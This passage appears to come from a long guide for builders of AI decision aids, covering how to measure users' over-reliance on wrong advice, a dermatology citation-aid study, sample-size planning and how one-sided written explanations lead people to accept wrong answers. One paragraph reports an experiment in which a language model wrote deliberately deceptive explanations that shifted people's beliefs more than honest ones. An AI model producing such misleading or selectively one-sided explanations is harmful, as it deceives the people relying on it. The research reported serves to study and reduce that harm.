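$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A doctor who first puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees the aid's figure of 60% and settles on 40% has a weight of 0.5. The measure is undefined if the doctor and the aid agree from the start. It also doesn't account for the accuracy of the advice, so the builder has to calculate it separately for advice that was close to the truth and advice that was far from it.

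### Confidence

An aid can also do harm by making people surer of a wrong answer. The Brier score from the house-price experiment captures this. With *pᵢ* as the probability given to the chosen answer in case *i*, and *oᵢ* as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its formula is

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Suppose the doctors are always 70% confident in their first answers and 80% confident in their final ones. Of their first answers, 140 are right and score 0.09 each, and 60 are wrong and score 0.49 each, for an average of 0.21. The average for the final answers is better, at 0.18. But in the 40 cases with wrong advice, the average worsens from 0.19 to 0.46.

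### Telling good advice from bad

A high adoption rate may mean that users recognise good advice, or only that they follow most advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates the two. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to cases in which the user's first answer differs from the aid's. The hit rate *H* is the share of right advice that users then follow, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of wrong advice that they follow. With *z* as the function that converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve,

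$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The sensitivity, *d′*, is zero if users can't tell right advice from wrong and grows as they get better at it. The criterion, *c*, measures their general willingness to follow advice. It is negative if they tend to accept advice and positive if they tend to reject it.

In the invented test, the doctors followed the advice in 30 of the 50 disagreements where it was right and 18 of the 30 where it was wrong. Both rates are 60%, so *d′* is 0 and *c* is −0.25. The doctors could not tell right advice from wrong, but their accuracy still rose because most of the advice was right.

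Including the cases in which doctor and aid agreed from the start can easily hide this. The doctors then end up with the aid's answer in 140 of the 160 cases where it is right and 28 of the 40 where it is wrong, which gives a *d′* of 0.63. That figure reflects what the doctors knew before they saw any advice.

Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with an aid adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These averages imply a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.4 and a criterion (*c*) of about 0.6, so people were slightly able to tell right answers from wrong ones and mostly kept their own. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that measuring only accuracy and reliance can miss a shift in the criterion caused by the aid's design.

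When each person sees only a few cases, a rate may be exactly 0 or 1, which makes *z* infinite. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. Someone who followed right advice five times out of five would then have a hit rate of 5.5/6, or 92%.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

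All the measures of over-reliance so far judge a decision by its outcome. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this can count sensible choices as over-reliance. A doctor who follows an aid that is nearly always right, and has no sign that this case is different, has made a good decision even if the aid turns out to be wrong.

They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the user follows the aid, and compare it with what an ideal decision-maker would do with the same information. In the invented test, the doctors followed the aid in 48 of 80 disagreements and were right in 42, while the aid was right in 50. If nothing in the cases could have helped the doctors tell good advice from bad, they should have followed the aid every time. By this standard they relied on it too little, even though their over-reliance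 was 70%.

Guo and colleagues then divide the shortfall into two losses, one from following the aid too often or too rarely and one from following it in the wrong cases. Here the doctors did exactly as well as if they had followed the aid in a random 60% of disagreements. Because the cases contained no useful clues, the whole shortfall of eight came from following the aid too rarely.

This is the fairer way to judge users. It is less useful for judging how dangerous the aid's errors are, because a user who always followed the aid would give up all 30 right answers that it contradicted. The retention rate measures that danger directly.

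### The dermatology citation study

Chanda and colleagues used the three-step test with 46 physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. After each answer, the physician saw the answer from CORA, the citation-based aid described earlier, with its sources. The physician then rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed the first answer. The display hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that their reputations couldn't affect the ratings. The invitations did not say that CORA would sometimes be wrong, and nobody received feedback.

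The test produced 736 pairs of answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Another 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

The published counts also allow a separate calculation for CORA's right and wrong answers.

| | Decisions | Right before | Right after |
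|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

So the harm follows the same pattern as in the invented test. Physicians changed 23 answers from right to wrong, but only 17 of those changes came after wrong advice. In the other six cases, CORA had just confirmed the right answer, which suggests that a few changes were slips or second thoughts.

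The adoption rate was 64.3% (110 of 171) and the retention rate was 64.6% (31 of 48). If everyone who gave up a right answer switched to CORA's, *d′* was 0.74 and *c* was almost zero. The physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent and did not generally lean towards accepting or rejecting it.

These averages hide a large difference, so the next table splits both rates by whether the physician rated at least one source as supporting CORA's answer. Brackets show 95% intervals.

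| | Supporting source | No supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice when initially wrong | 93 of 121, 76.9% (67.8–84.9%) | 17 of 50, 34.0% (20.8–47.7%) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23, 34.8% (17.2–52.6%) | 23 of 25, 92.0% (79.2–100%) |

Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer almost always resisted it. Those who thought a source supported it gave up their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time. They accounted for 15 of the 17 cases in which wrong advice led a physician to abandon a correct answer.

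### What caused the difference

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the ratings were unrelated to the decisions, and all 48 decisions were independent, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur about once in 28,000 tries. The decisions were not fully independent, because three physicians answered many of the same questions. The published intervals account for differences between physicians but not between questions, so they are probably somewhat too narrow. The interval from 17% to 53% is already wide, ranging from five in six physicians giving up their right answer to fewer than half doing so.

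Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations, so it is harder to tell whether the citations caused the physicians to change their minds. They recorded each physician's opinion of the citations after the physician had seen CORA's answer. A physician who was already wavering could have found the answer convincing and then rated its sources generously.

The counts fit that explanation equally well. Suppose that 17 of the 48 physicians' right answers were guesses, and that the physicians would abandon these whenever CORA disagreed, whatever sources it showed. If they rated a source as supportive in 15 of those 17 cases (88%) and in 8 of the 31 cases where they felt sure (26%), the counts would match the table above exactly, even though the citations had no effect on the final answers.

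The question itself could also be responsible. When a wrong answer is nearly right, its sources tend to be relevant, and physicians tend to be tempted to accept it even if they never read those sources. Physicians were told to rate the sources regardless of whether they believed CORA's answer, which should have reduced the first problem but could not have affected this one.

In signal detection terms, *d′* measures how well physicians told right advice from wrong, and *c* measures how reluctant they were to follow advice of either kind. With a supporting source, *d′* was 0.34 and *c* was −0.56, compared with 0.99 and 0.91 without one. A rough calculation that treats the decisions as independent puts the difference in *c* at 1.5, give or take 0.5, so physicians who saw support were clearly more willing to follow advice, whether right or wrong. They may also have been worse at telling the two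 apart, but the difference in *d′* (0.65, give or take 1.0) is too uncertain to establish this.

The physicians' readiness to follow CORA was reasonable. There were 144 cases in which a physician who disagreed with CORA saw a supporting source and one of the two was right. CORA was right in 121 of them. If the physicians had followed it every time, they would have given 121 right answers instead of 101. Guo and colleagues describe this situation, in which users who follow wrong advice are still using a cue that usually works.

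The study also cannot show how much of the overall improvement came from the citations, because no group saw CORA's answers without them. Some of the improvement might also have come from physicians reconsidering their answers. This effect seems small, since physicians corrected none of their 44 wrong answers on questions that CORA also got wrong, though those questions may have been harder.

A builder can still use the result as a warning that when CORA's answer is wrong, having a physician rate a source as supporting it offers little protection. The study does not show that removing or changing the citations would save the 15 answers.

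### A randomised test and its size

Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately. One way is to take questions that the aid got wrong and prepare two displays of the same wrong answer for each. One display cites passages that independent experts judged to support the answer, and the other cites passages on the same topic that they judged not to support it. The builder can find supportive passages by searching for the wrong answer by name.

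The physician answers first, and then the software picks one of the two displays at random. It does the same for questions that the aid got right, so the test also measures how much supportive citations help. Participants should rate the sources only after giving a final answer, because rating them earlier could influence the decision.

The main result is the difference between the displays in how often physicians who were initially right keep their answer. Selecting physicians by their first answer is safe because they give it before the display is randomly chosen. Selecting them by whether they found the citation supportive would bring back the original problem.

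The number of decisions needed for each display is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the retention rates with the two displays. The constants give a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The examples below are centred on 65%, close to the overall retention rate in the dermatology study.

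| Retention with the two displays | Difference | Decisions per display |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 30 points | 48 |
| 75% and 55% | 20 points | 115 |
| 70% and 60% | 10 points | 473 |

If the true difference were the 57 points found in the dermatology study, about ten decisions per display would be enough to detect it. Planning for a difference that large would be rash, because some of it may come from physicians who were unsure and questions whose wrong options were tempting. A difference of 20 points would still matter to anyone using the aid, and detecting it takes 230 decisions in total.

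A decision is usable only if the physician was initially right, which happened in only 52% of the cases where CORA was wrong. Decisions by the same physician also tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information. The standard correction multiplies the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of usable decisions per physician and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If each physician sees four wrong answers, *m* is about 2.1, and an assumed *ρ* of 0.1 makes the multiplier 1.11. The test then needs 255 usable decisions, which requires about 490 cases of wrong advice and 123 physicians. The dermatology study had 92 such cases. The correction is larger than necessary if each physician sees both displays, because differences between physicians then partly cancel out.

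The same question can be used in many of the 490 cases. Forty wrong answers, each shown to about 12 physicians, would be enough to keep one or two unusual questions from determining the result. Forty shouldn't be hard to find, since CORA was wrong on about 266 (13.6%) of the 1,958 questions from which the researchers drew their sample.

### Adding wrong cases on purpose

CORA was wrong in one decision out of eight, so a physician who answered 16 questions saw two wrong answers on average. At that rate, the randomised test would need about 220 physicians instead of 123. Adding wrong cases greatly reduces the number of physicians needed, and the reduction grows as the aid's errors become rarer. An aid that is wrong once in 100 cases is almost impossible to test without adding wrong cases.

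When a test includes more wrong advice than the model normally gives, overall accuracy no longer indicates how well people would do in ordinary use. Schemmer and colleagues tested people on spotting fake hotel reviews with a model that was 86% accurate, but chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. In the group that saw advice without explanations, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%, which makes the aid look useless.

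A formula from Berger and colleagues shows what the same behaviour would mean with the model's normal accuracy. If *h* is the users' accuracy alone and *a* is the aid's accuracy,

$$\text{accuracy with aid} = ha + h(1-a) \times \text{retention} + (1-h)a \times \text{adoption}$$

Users in this group had a retention rate of 71.9% and an adoption rate of 29.6%. With *a* at 50%, the formula gives 54%, close to the observed figure. With *a* at 86%, it gives 65%, so the same users would gain about nine points from the aid. The formula assumes that users find cases equally difficult whether the advice is right or wrong.

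The builder needs to adjust in the same way for the strength of the evidence. A test that includes only errors with supportive citations might find a retention rate of 35%, as in the dermatology study, where the rate for all wrong advice was 65%. The lower figure describes the errors that most need attention, but it isn't the rate at which users will resist the aid's errors in general.

Measuring the aid's ordinary error rate requires a separate sample of unselected cases, as a calibration check does. Even the dermatology questions don't quite provide one, because the researchers used only those for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, 45% of the original set. In a clinic, CORA would also get questions like the other 55%, and it might be wrong more often.

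Reweighting can't correct for changes in users' behavior. People who see many errors may grow suspicious but might be less careful with an aid that is nearly always right. The test would then understate how often users follow wrong advice in practice. A builder can check by giving some participants two wrong answers in 16 and others four, then comparing how well the two groups resist the same errors. If the first group resists less, the retention rate in ordinary use is probably lower than the test suggests.

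## What one-sided explanations of wrong advice do to judgement

Someone who adopts an aid's wrong answer may be influenced by the answer, the reasons given for it, or both. To separate these effects, an experiment needs to compare people who work alone, people who see only the wrong answer, and people who see the same answer with a one-sided explanation, which argues for that answer and leaves out the case against it. The difference between the first two groups measures the effect of the answer, and the difference between the last two measures what the explanation adds.

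### Wrong answers without reasons

Wrong advice given without an explanation misled professionals long before language models existed. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997), Smith, McCoy and Layton tested a flight-planning aid on airline dispatchers and pilots, who were more likely to choose a poor route if the aid had suggested it. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (2003), Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti asked 30 hospital residents to read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with and without a computer's interpretation. When the computer was wrong, the residents agreed with it about two-thirds of the time if they saw its interpretation and about a third of the time if they didn't. So they would have made about half of the mistakes they made with the wrong interpretation even if they hadn't seen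 it.

Dratsch and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 27 radiologists, who rated how suspicious mammograms looked. In 12 of 40 cases, the radiologists saw a deliberately wrong rating that supposedly came from an AI system. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Right suggestions probably raised the higher figures, so these gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, but they are too large for that to be the whole explanation.

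### What the reasons add

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of both effects. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026 under a new title, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In one of its two experiments, 623 members of the public judged whether photographed moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the aid was right about ten and wrong about two.

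Everyone saw the aid's prediction and its confidence. Some people saw nothing else, while others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the model, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with people's judgements without the aid.

| Display | Aid right | Aid wrong |
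|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The bare prediction accounts for about 70% of the loss in the last row (14.6 of 21.1 points), and the written reasons account for the other 6.5 points. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimate that the reasons add 4.8 points to the loss, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.3. The reasons therefore probably do add harm, but the amount is very uncertain.

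Written explanations also produced the largest average improvement, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction, because the aid was usually right. Anyone choosing a display by average accuracy would have picked the one that did the most harm when the aid was wrong. Based on the figures in the table, written explanations give a better average than bare predictions if the aid is right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but a missed melanoma is more serious than other errors.

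The explanations relied on features that were ambiguous or only partly present in the photograph, and rarely mentioned signs that were absent. For one harmless but irregular mole that the aid had called a melanoma, the explanation was that the two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign, but irregular harmless moles can have it too. The reader learned something relevant about the mole, but not how often harmless moles are asymmetric.

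Heat maps added less than a point to the harm in this experiment, and a large study of clinicians also found no detectable added harm from them. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 clinicians short case histories of patients with breathing problems. Some cases came with predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without a heat map and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The heat maps were meant to reveal the bias by highlighting irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but most clinicians apparently did not notice or did not know what to make of it.

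### More agreement without more accuracy

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied how persuasive its explanations were, whereas the skin study compared written explanations with other kinds. The 320 participants predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. A quarter of participants saw only the predictions. The others also saw explanations that were neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

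People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase with the somewhat persuasive version was not quite significant, and agreement fell back with the extreme one, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. These results did not match the researchers' expectation that more persuasive explanations would increase agreement and reduce accuracy.

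More agreement with an aid that is usually right ought to improve accuracy, so it's worth asking why it didn't. With two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice is automatically right. If the aid is right with probability *a*, and users follow right advice at rate *R* and wrong advice at rate *W*,

$$\text{accuracy} = aR + (1-a)(1-W)$$

With *a* at 70%, a rise of 3 points in *R* adds 2.1 points to accuracy, and a rise of 7 points in *W* subtracts 2.1. The two effects therefore cancel out if explanations increase agreement with wrong advice a little more than twice as much as with right advice. An exploratory analysis was consistent with this, as agreement rose for both right and wrong predictions, and much of the increase came from the wrong ones. But a modest gain could also have gone undetected, because each display had only 80 participants.

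The study's design probably also limited the harm. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they had 20 chances to discover that a fluent explanation could support wrong advice. Users of a diagnostic aid may wait months to learn whether they were right, or never find out.

A field experiment also found that adding reasons to AI recommendations increased agreement without improving decisions, compared with recommendations alone. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied 228 evaluators who made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 proposals for a global health competition. The evaluators worked alone, with bare recommendations from GPT-4, or with recommendations and reasons. Those with either kind of AI help screened better than those working alone, and were 19% more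 likely to reach the decision the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection.

Quality is harder to measure here than in dermatology, because nobody can look up whether a young project deserved to advance. The experiment therefore can't show how many of the extra agreements were mistakes. Lane and colleagues report signs that the explanations led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential, but they present this as a concern rather than a firm result.

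In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier version of the study, evaluators followed the AI's recommendations to reject on subjective grounds 12 percentage points more often when the AI explained them. When the grounds were objective, they followed the recommendations about equally often with or without an explanation. Unlike a factual reason for rejection, a well-written opinion about a project's promise gives evaluators nothing to check against the application, and the model can write such an opinion for either decision.

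### Less checking

Reasons might increase reliance by replacing work that users would otherwise do themselves. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) observed this directly in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people to assess eight factual claims with an aid that predicted whether each was true. For each claim, participants could click to open two evidence documents, and they chose either to use the aid's prediction or to do more research.

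Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 57% of those who saw an explanation of the prediction and 55% of those who saw an explanation of why the aid was uncertain. The researchers assigned the displays at random, so the explanations very probably caused the difference.

But this drop in checking did not lead to significantly more mistakes.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the prediction | Reasons for uncertainty |
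|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used right predictions | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong predictions | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

If "do more research" counts as rejecting the advice, these averages give a sensitivity (*d′*, the measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong) of about 1.0 in all three groups. People who skipped a document may have judged correctly that they had already read enough. Several also said that the explanations helped them spot places where the aid's reasoning did not match the evidence.

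Checking was unusually easy in this setting because the documents were in the same window and the researchers told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable. In earlier studies where aids linked to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people followed the links, according to Warren and colleagues, so most people could not have noticed if an explanation misrepresented its source.

In the pathology experiment described earlier, Rosbach and colleagues also found signs that their experts relied more on the aid when they had limited time. Busy clinicians would also most want a summary they didn't have to check when they were short of time.

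### Fluency taken for accuracy

People may believe a clear, confident paragraph because it is easy to follow. Xu and colleagues found some support for this when they asked three dermatologists to rate the explanations for correctness and usefulness. Among the poorly rated explanations, written ones raised the public's accuracy by 9 points more than similar images and 12 points more than heat maps when the aid was right. A poor written explanation gives readers little good reason to accept the prediction, so the way it reads seems to have persuaded them. Poor heat maps could also have confused people and made them less willing to follow the aid.

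When the aid was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts also found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. This may be because non-experts lack the medical knowledge to test a specific statement, and a vague one is harder to contradict by looking at the photograph.

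Lane and colleagues found that evaluators agreed with the AI more often when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. They interpret this as evaluators using a shortcut, taking a coherent story as a sign of a sound decision. This result is weaker than their main one because they did not randomly assign persuasive and unpersuasive reasons to the same recommendation. The AI may have written its most coherent explanations for the proposals with the most obvious faults.

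Forceful language can make an explanation less effective. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the extremely persuasive explanations produced less agreement than the neutral ones. People who read the extremely persuasive versions also took much longer to decide, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared. People may be more wary of an aid that sounds like an advertisement than of a calm summary of selected evidence. Statistics can also reassure people. Some participants in the fact-checking study thought documents with statistics were more credible, although they didn't know where any of the documents came from.

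In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write honest and deceptive explanations of whether statements such as news headlines were true. The deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than the honest ones. They also increased belief in false headlines more than simply labelling the headlines as true did. People found explanations with invalid logic less credible, so they were not responding to fluency alone.

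This is evidence that reasons can make a wrong answer much more harmful, but the explanations in that experiment were designed to mislead. A model that can invent facts has more ways to support a wrong answer than one that must describe a real mole. But a careful reader can look up an invented fact and disprove it, which often isn't possible when an ordinary aid selects true statements that favour its answer.

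### Anchoring

Anchoring on the first answer can explain much of the effect of wrong advice given without reasons, since people can anchor on an answer without being given reasons for it. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists' estimates with the aid depended nearly as much on its suggestion as on their own earlier estimates. Averaging two estimates is sensible if both are about equally accurate, but it becomes a bias when people give a bad suggestion as much weight as a good one.

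Xu and colleagues varied the order to see whether reasons strengthen the effect. Half the participants answered before they saw the aid. The other half saw the aid first, answered, and then answered again after it disappeared. The two groups' final accuracy was about the same.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless argue that seeing the aid first makes people more deferential. They classified participants as deferential if they were never right when the aid was wrong. The share of deferential participants averaged 8.4 points higher among members of the public who saw the aid first, but the difference was not significant after adjustment. In the second experiment, with primary care physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in a group given written explanations. The 153 physicians were divided among eight groups of about 19, so this increase amounts to only three or four people.

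The recommendation to show the aid second is therefore stronger than the evidence for it. There is still a practical argument for this order, because a user who has written down a different answer has at least one alternative in mind when the explanation appears.

### Evidence that users forget is missing

A one-sided explanation would do much less harm if readers allowed for what it left out, and a classic model in economics predicts that they will. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can choose what to disclose but can't lie. The seller of the best product has a reason to prove its quality. Buyers then know that a seller who stays silent doesn't have the best product, so the seller of the next best has a reason to disclose too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower quality in turn. Eventually, buyers treat silence as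 a sign of the lowest quality, so sellers gain nothing by hiding bad news.

The same reasoning would protect a sceptical user from selected evidence. Suppose an aid always checks six independent features of a case, and each feature has a likelihood ratio of either 2 or ½ for the option the aid supports. The aid shows only the features that favour that option. If it shows four, the user can infer that the other two counted against it.

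| Features shown | Ratio from those shown | Ratio from all six | Probability if the user ignores the omissions | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 97% | 94% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 94% | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 89% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | ¼ | 80% | 20% |

The probabilities assume even prior odds. In the last row, a reader who takes two good reasons at face value is 80% sure of an option that has only a 20% chance of being true. The reader would reach the correct figure from the same display by remembering the four missing features.

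Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people make this sort of correction. Participants estimated an average from numbers that a computer had drawn at random, but the computer tended to show them only numbers that agreed with what they had seen first. They knew how it chose which numbers to show, so they could have roughly worked out the missing ones.

In a similar example, six numbers are each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, with every value equally likely. Someone sees 110, 130 and 150 and knows that the other three are below 100. Numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six is (110 + 130 + 150 + 3 × 70)/6 = 100. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130.

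A substantial share of Enke's participants averaged only the numbers they could see. His follow-up experiments suggest that many of them did this because the hidden numbers never came to mind, not because the arithmetic was difficult or because they chose to ignore those numbers. People made the mistake more often when the problem was more complex, so a doctor weighing ten findings may be especially prone to it.

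Milgrom's buyers also have advantages over the user of a decision aid, because they know that the seller has the missing information and which way the seller wants to persuade them. A doctor who reads two well-chosen paragraphs usually doesn't know whether the aid examined two sources or fifty. The aid has no obvious interest in the answer either, so the doctor has less reason to be suspicious. Even someone who reasoned as Milgrom's buyers do couldn't fill in the table above without knowing that there were six features.

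Enke's task used abstract numbers, so its results may not carry over to medical explanations. None of the experiments on written explanations described here measured whether users correct for missing evidence when told how much the aid left out. Of the four mechanisms, this one has the cleanest laboratory evidence but the least direct testing on actual aids.

### Experts and lay users

Experts should be harder to mislead, because they can recall the missing side of the argument. Xu and colleagues tested this with the 153 primary care physicians, who saw photographs of skin conditions and entered their top three diagnoses. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with them. The researchers conclude that physicians resist bad advice. Their lead author told Zewe that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the aid against it,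 while a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion.

The figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Working alone, the physicians put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. If that rate also held for the cases in which the aid was wrong, their accuracy could not have fallen by more than 11.5 points, even if they had always followed its advice. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the aid's wrong diagnosis would also appear unaffected, because their accuracy would not change.

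The retention rate from the previous section (the share of right first answers that people keep after wrong advice) would avoid this problem, but the experiment had too little data to estimate it. Physicians saw about 2.5 wrong predictions each, or some 380 in total. If 11.5% of their first answers in these cases were right, that would be only about 44 cases, or 11 for each kind of display.

The researchers' measure of deference has a related flaw, because it can class people as deferential even if they ignored the aid. A physician who ignored it and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting two wrong-advice cases wrong and so being classed as deferential. For a member of the public who ignored it and was right 70% of the time, the chance would be 9%. The finding that deferential participants were less accurate without the aid is therefore hard to interpret, since less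 accurate people are more likely to meet the definition even if they don't defer.

The physicians can be compared more fairly with 320 medical students who did the same task. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among the students. This is consistent with expertise offering some protection, though the same flaw in the measure could explain part of the difference.

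Other studies suggest that experience helps but is far from enough. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the aid, and warn that these pathologists may also reject good advice as a result. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study did much better than the beginners but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms. In the screening experiment by Lane and colleagues, explanations influenced experts and non-experts in the same way. Experts deciding whether a project is promising have little firm knowledge to check the explanation against.

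Roy and colleagues cite an analysis of computer-aided mammography by Povyakalo and colleagues in which the best readers did worse with the aid. The aid raised the share of cancers that the least discerning readers found by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discerning. Six readers are too few to support a general rule, but the result is plausible because people who are already good at a task gain little from right advice and have more right answers that wrong advice could change.

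In the skin study, written explanations improved physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points for a bare prediction, though the difference was not statistically significant. But the explanations brought physicians' confidence closer into line with their accuracy, raising the correlation between the two from 0.08 without the aid to 0.49. The accuracy figures don't capture this benefit, which matters because a physician who is wrong but unsure may order another test.

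### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Some experiments have found that explanations make people better at rejecting wrong advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, for example by highlighting its route, people followed fewer wrong answers than with the answer alone. Explanations did not have this benefit when checking them took as much work as solving the maze. People also checked more when they had more money at stake.

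Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a matter of costs and benefits. In a simplified version, a user who believes that the aid is wrong with probability *p*, and would lose *L* by following a wrong answer, should check the answer if

$$p \times L > c$$

where *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose the aid is wrong one time in ten and a mistake costs £2. Checking is then worth 20p. A user whose time is worth 50p a minute won't spend two minutes solving the maze again, but will spend ten seconds tracing a highlighted line. On this account, someone who follows a wrong answer without checking may be lazy in an entirely reasonable way, and making checks cheaper will do more than telling people to be careful.

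Explanations may also have helped in other studies because they were easy to check. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, asked 4,302 online participants to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. The participants could compare the explanation with the text of the report, which is easier than judging whether a mole is irregular enough to worry about. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles) of 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. Dermatologists are trained to look for the features that such explanations describe, so they can check them quickly. The effect varied between dermatologists,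 with 34 improving and 20 getting worse.

An explanation that is easy to check helps users catch an error only if the check can expose it. A highlighted route through a maze allows such a check, because the answer is wrong if the route crosses a wall and right if it reaches the exit without crossing one. The statement that a mole's two halves don't match is just as easy to check, but a user who confirms it has learned only that the mole is asymmetrical. Question 9 of the house-price experiment had the same weakness.

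The citations that physicians accepted as support for CORA's wrong answers did too. A builder who wants explanations to help users catch errors therefore has to ask what a user would find when checking the explanation for a wrong answer. If everything in it is true, making it quicker to verify will only make people surer of the mistake.

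## Choosing whether to show one answer, both sides or every option

When an explanation leaves out the opposing case, the obvious remedy is to show that case too. A builder can do this in several ways, or can withhold the aid's answer until the user has given their own. The table lists what each display might show the doctor in the ramipril example, where asthma is causing the cough but the aid favours the drug as the cause.

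| Display | What the doctor sees | What could reveal the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | "Ramipril" | Only the doctor's own knowledge |
| One-sided explanation | "Ramipril", with two accurate passages about cough as a side effect | Nothing in the passages |
| Two-sided explanation | The same, plus the fact that the cough is worse after running | The argument against ramipril |
| Evidence for every option | Separate evidence for ramipril, asthma and acid reflux | The comparison with asthma, if asthma is on the list |
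| Two AI systems arguing opposite answers | A case for ramipril and a case for one rival | The rival case, if the rival is asthma |
| No advice until the doctor has answered | Nothing, and then "ramipril" | A different first answer, but this doctor already suspects ramipril |

A two-sided explanation, evidence for every option or a debate helps only if the aid finds something that counts against ramipril. Delayed advice helps only if the doctor has a better idea than the aid. If neither condition holds, the doctor will probably settle on ramipril whichever display the builder chose.

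### Two-sided explanations

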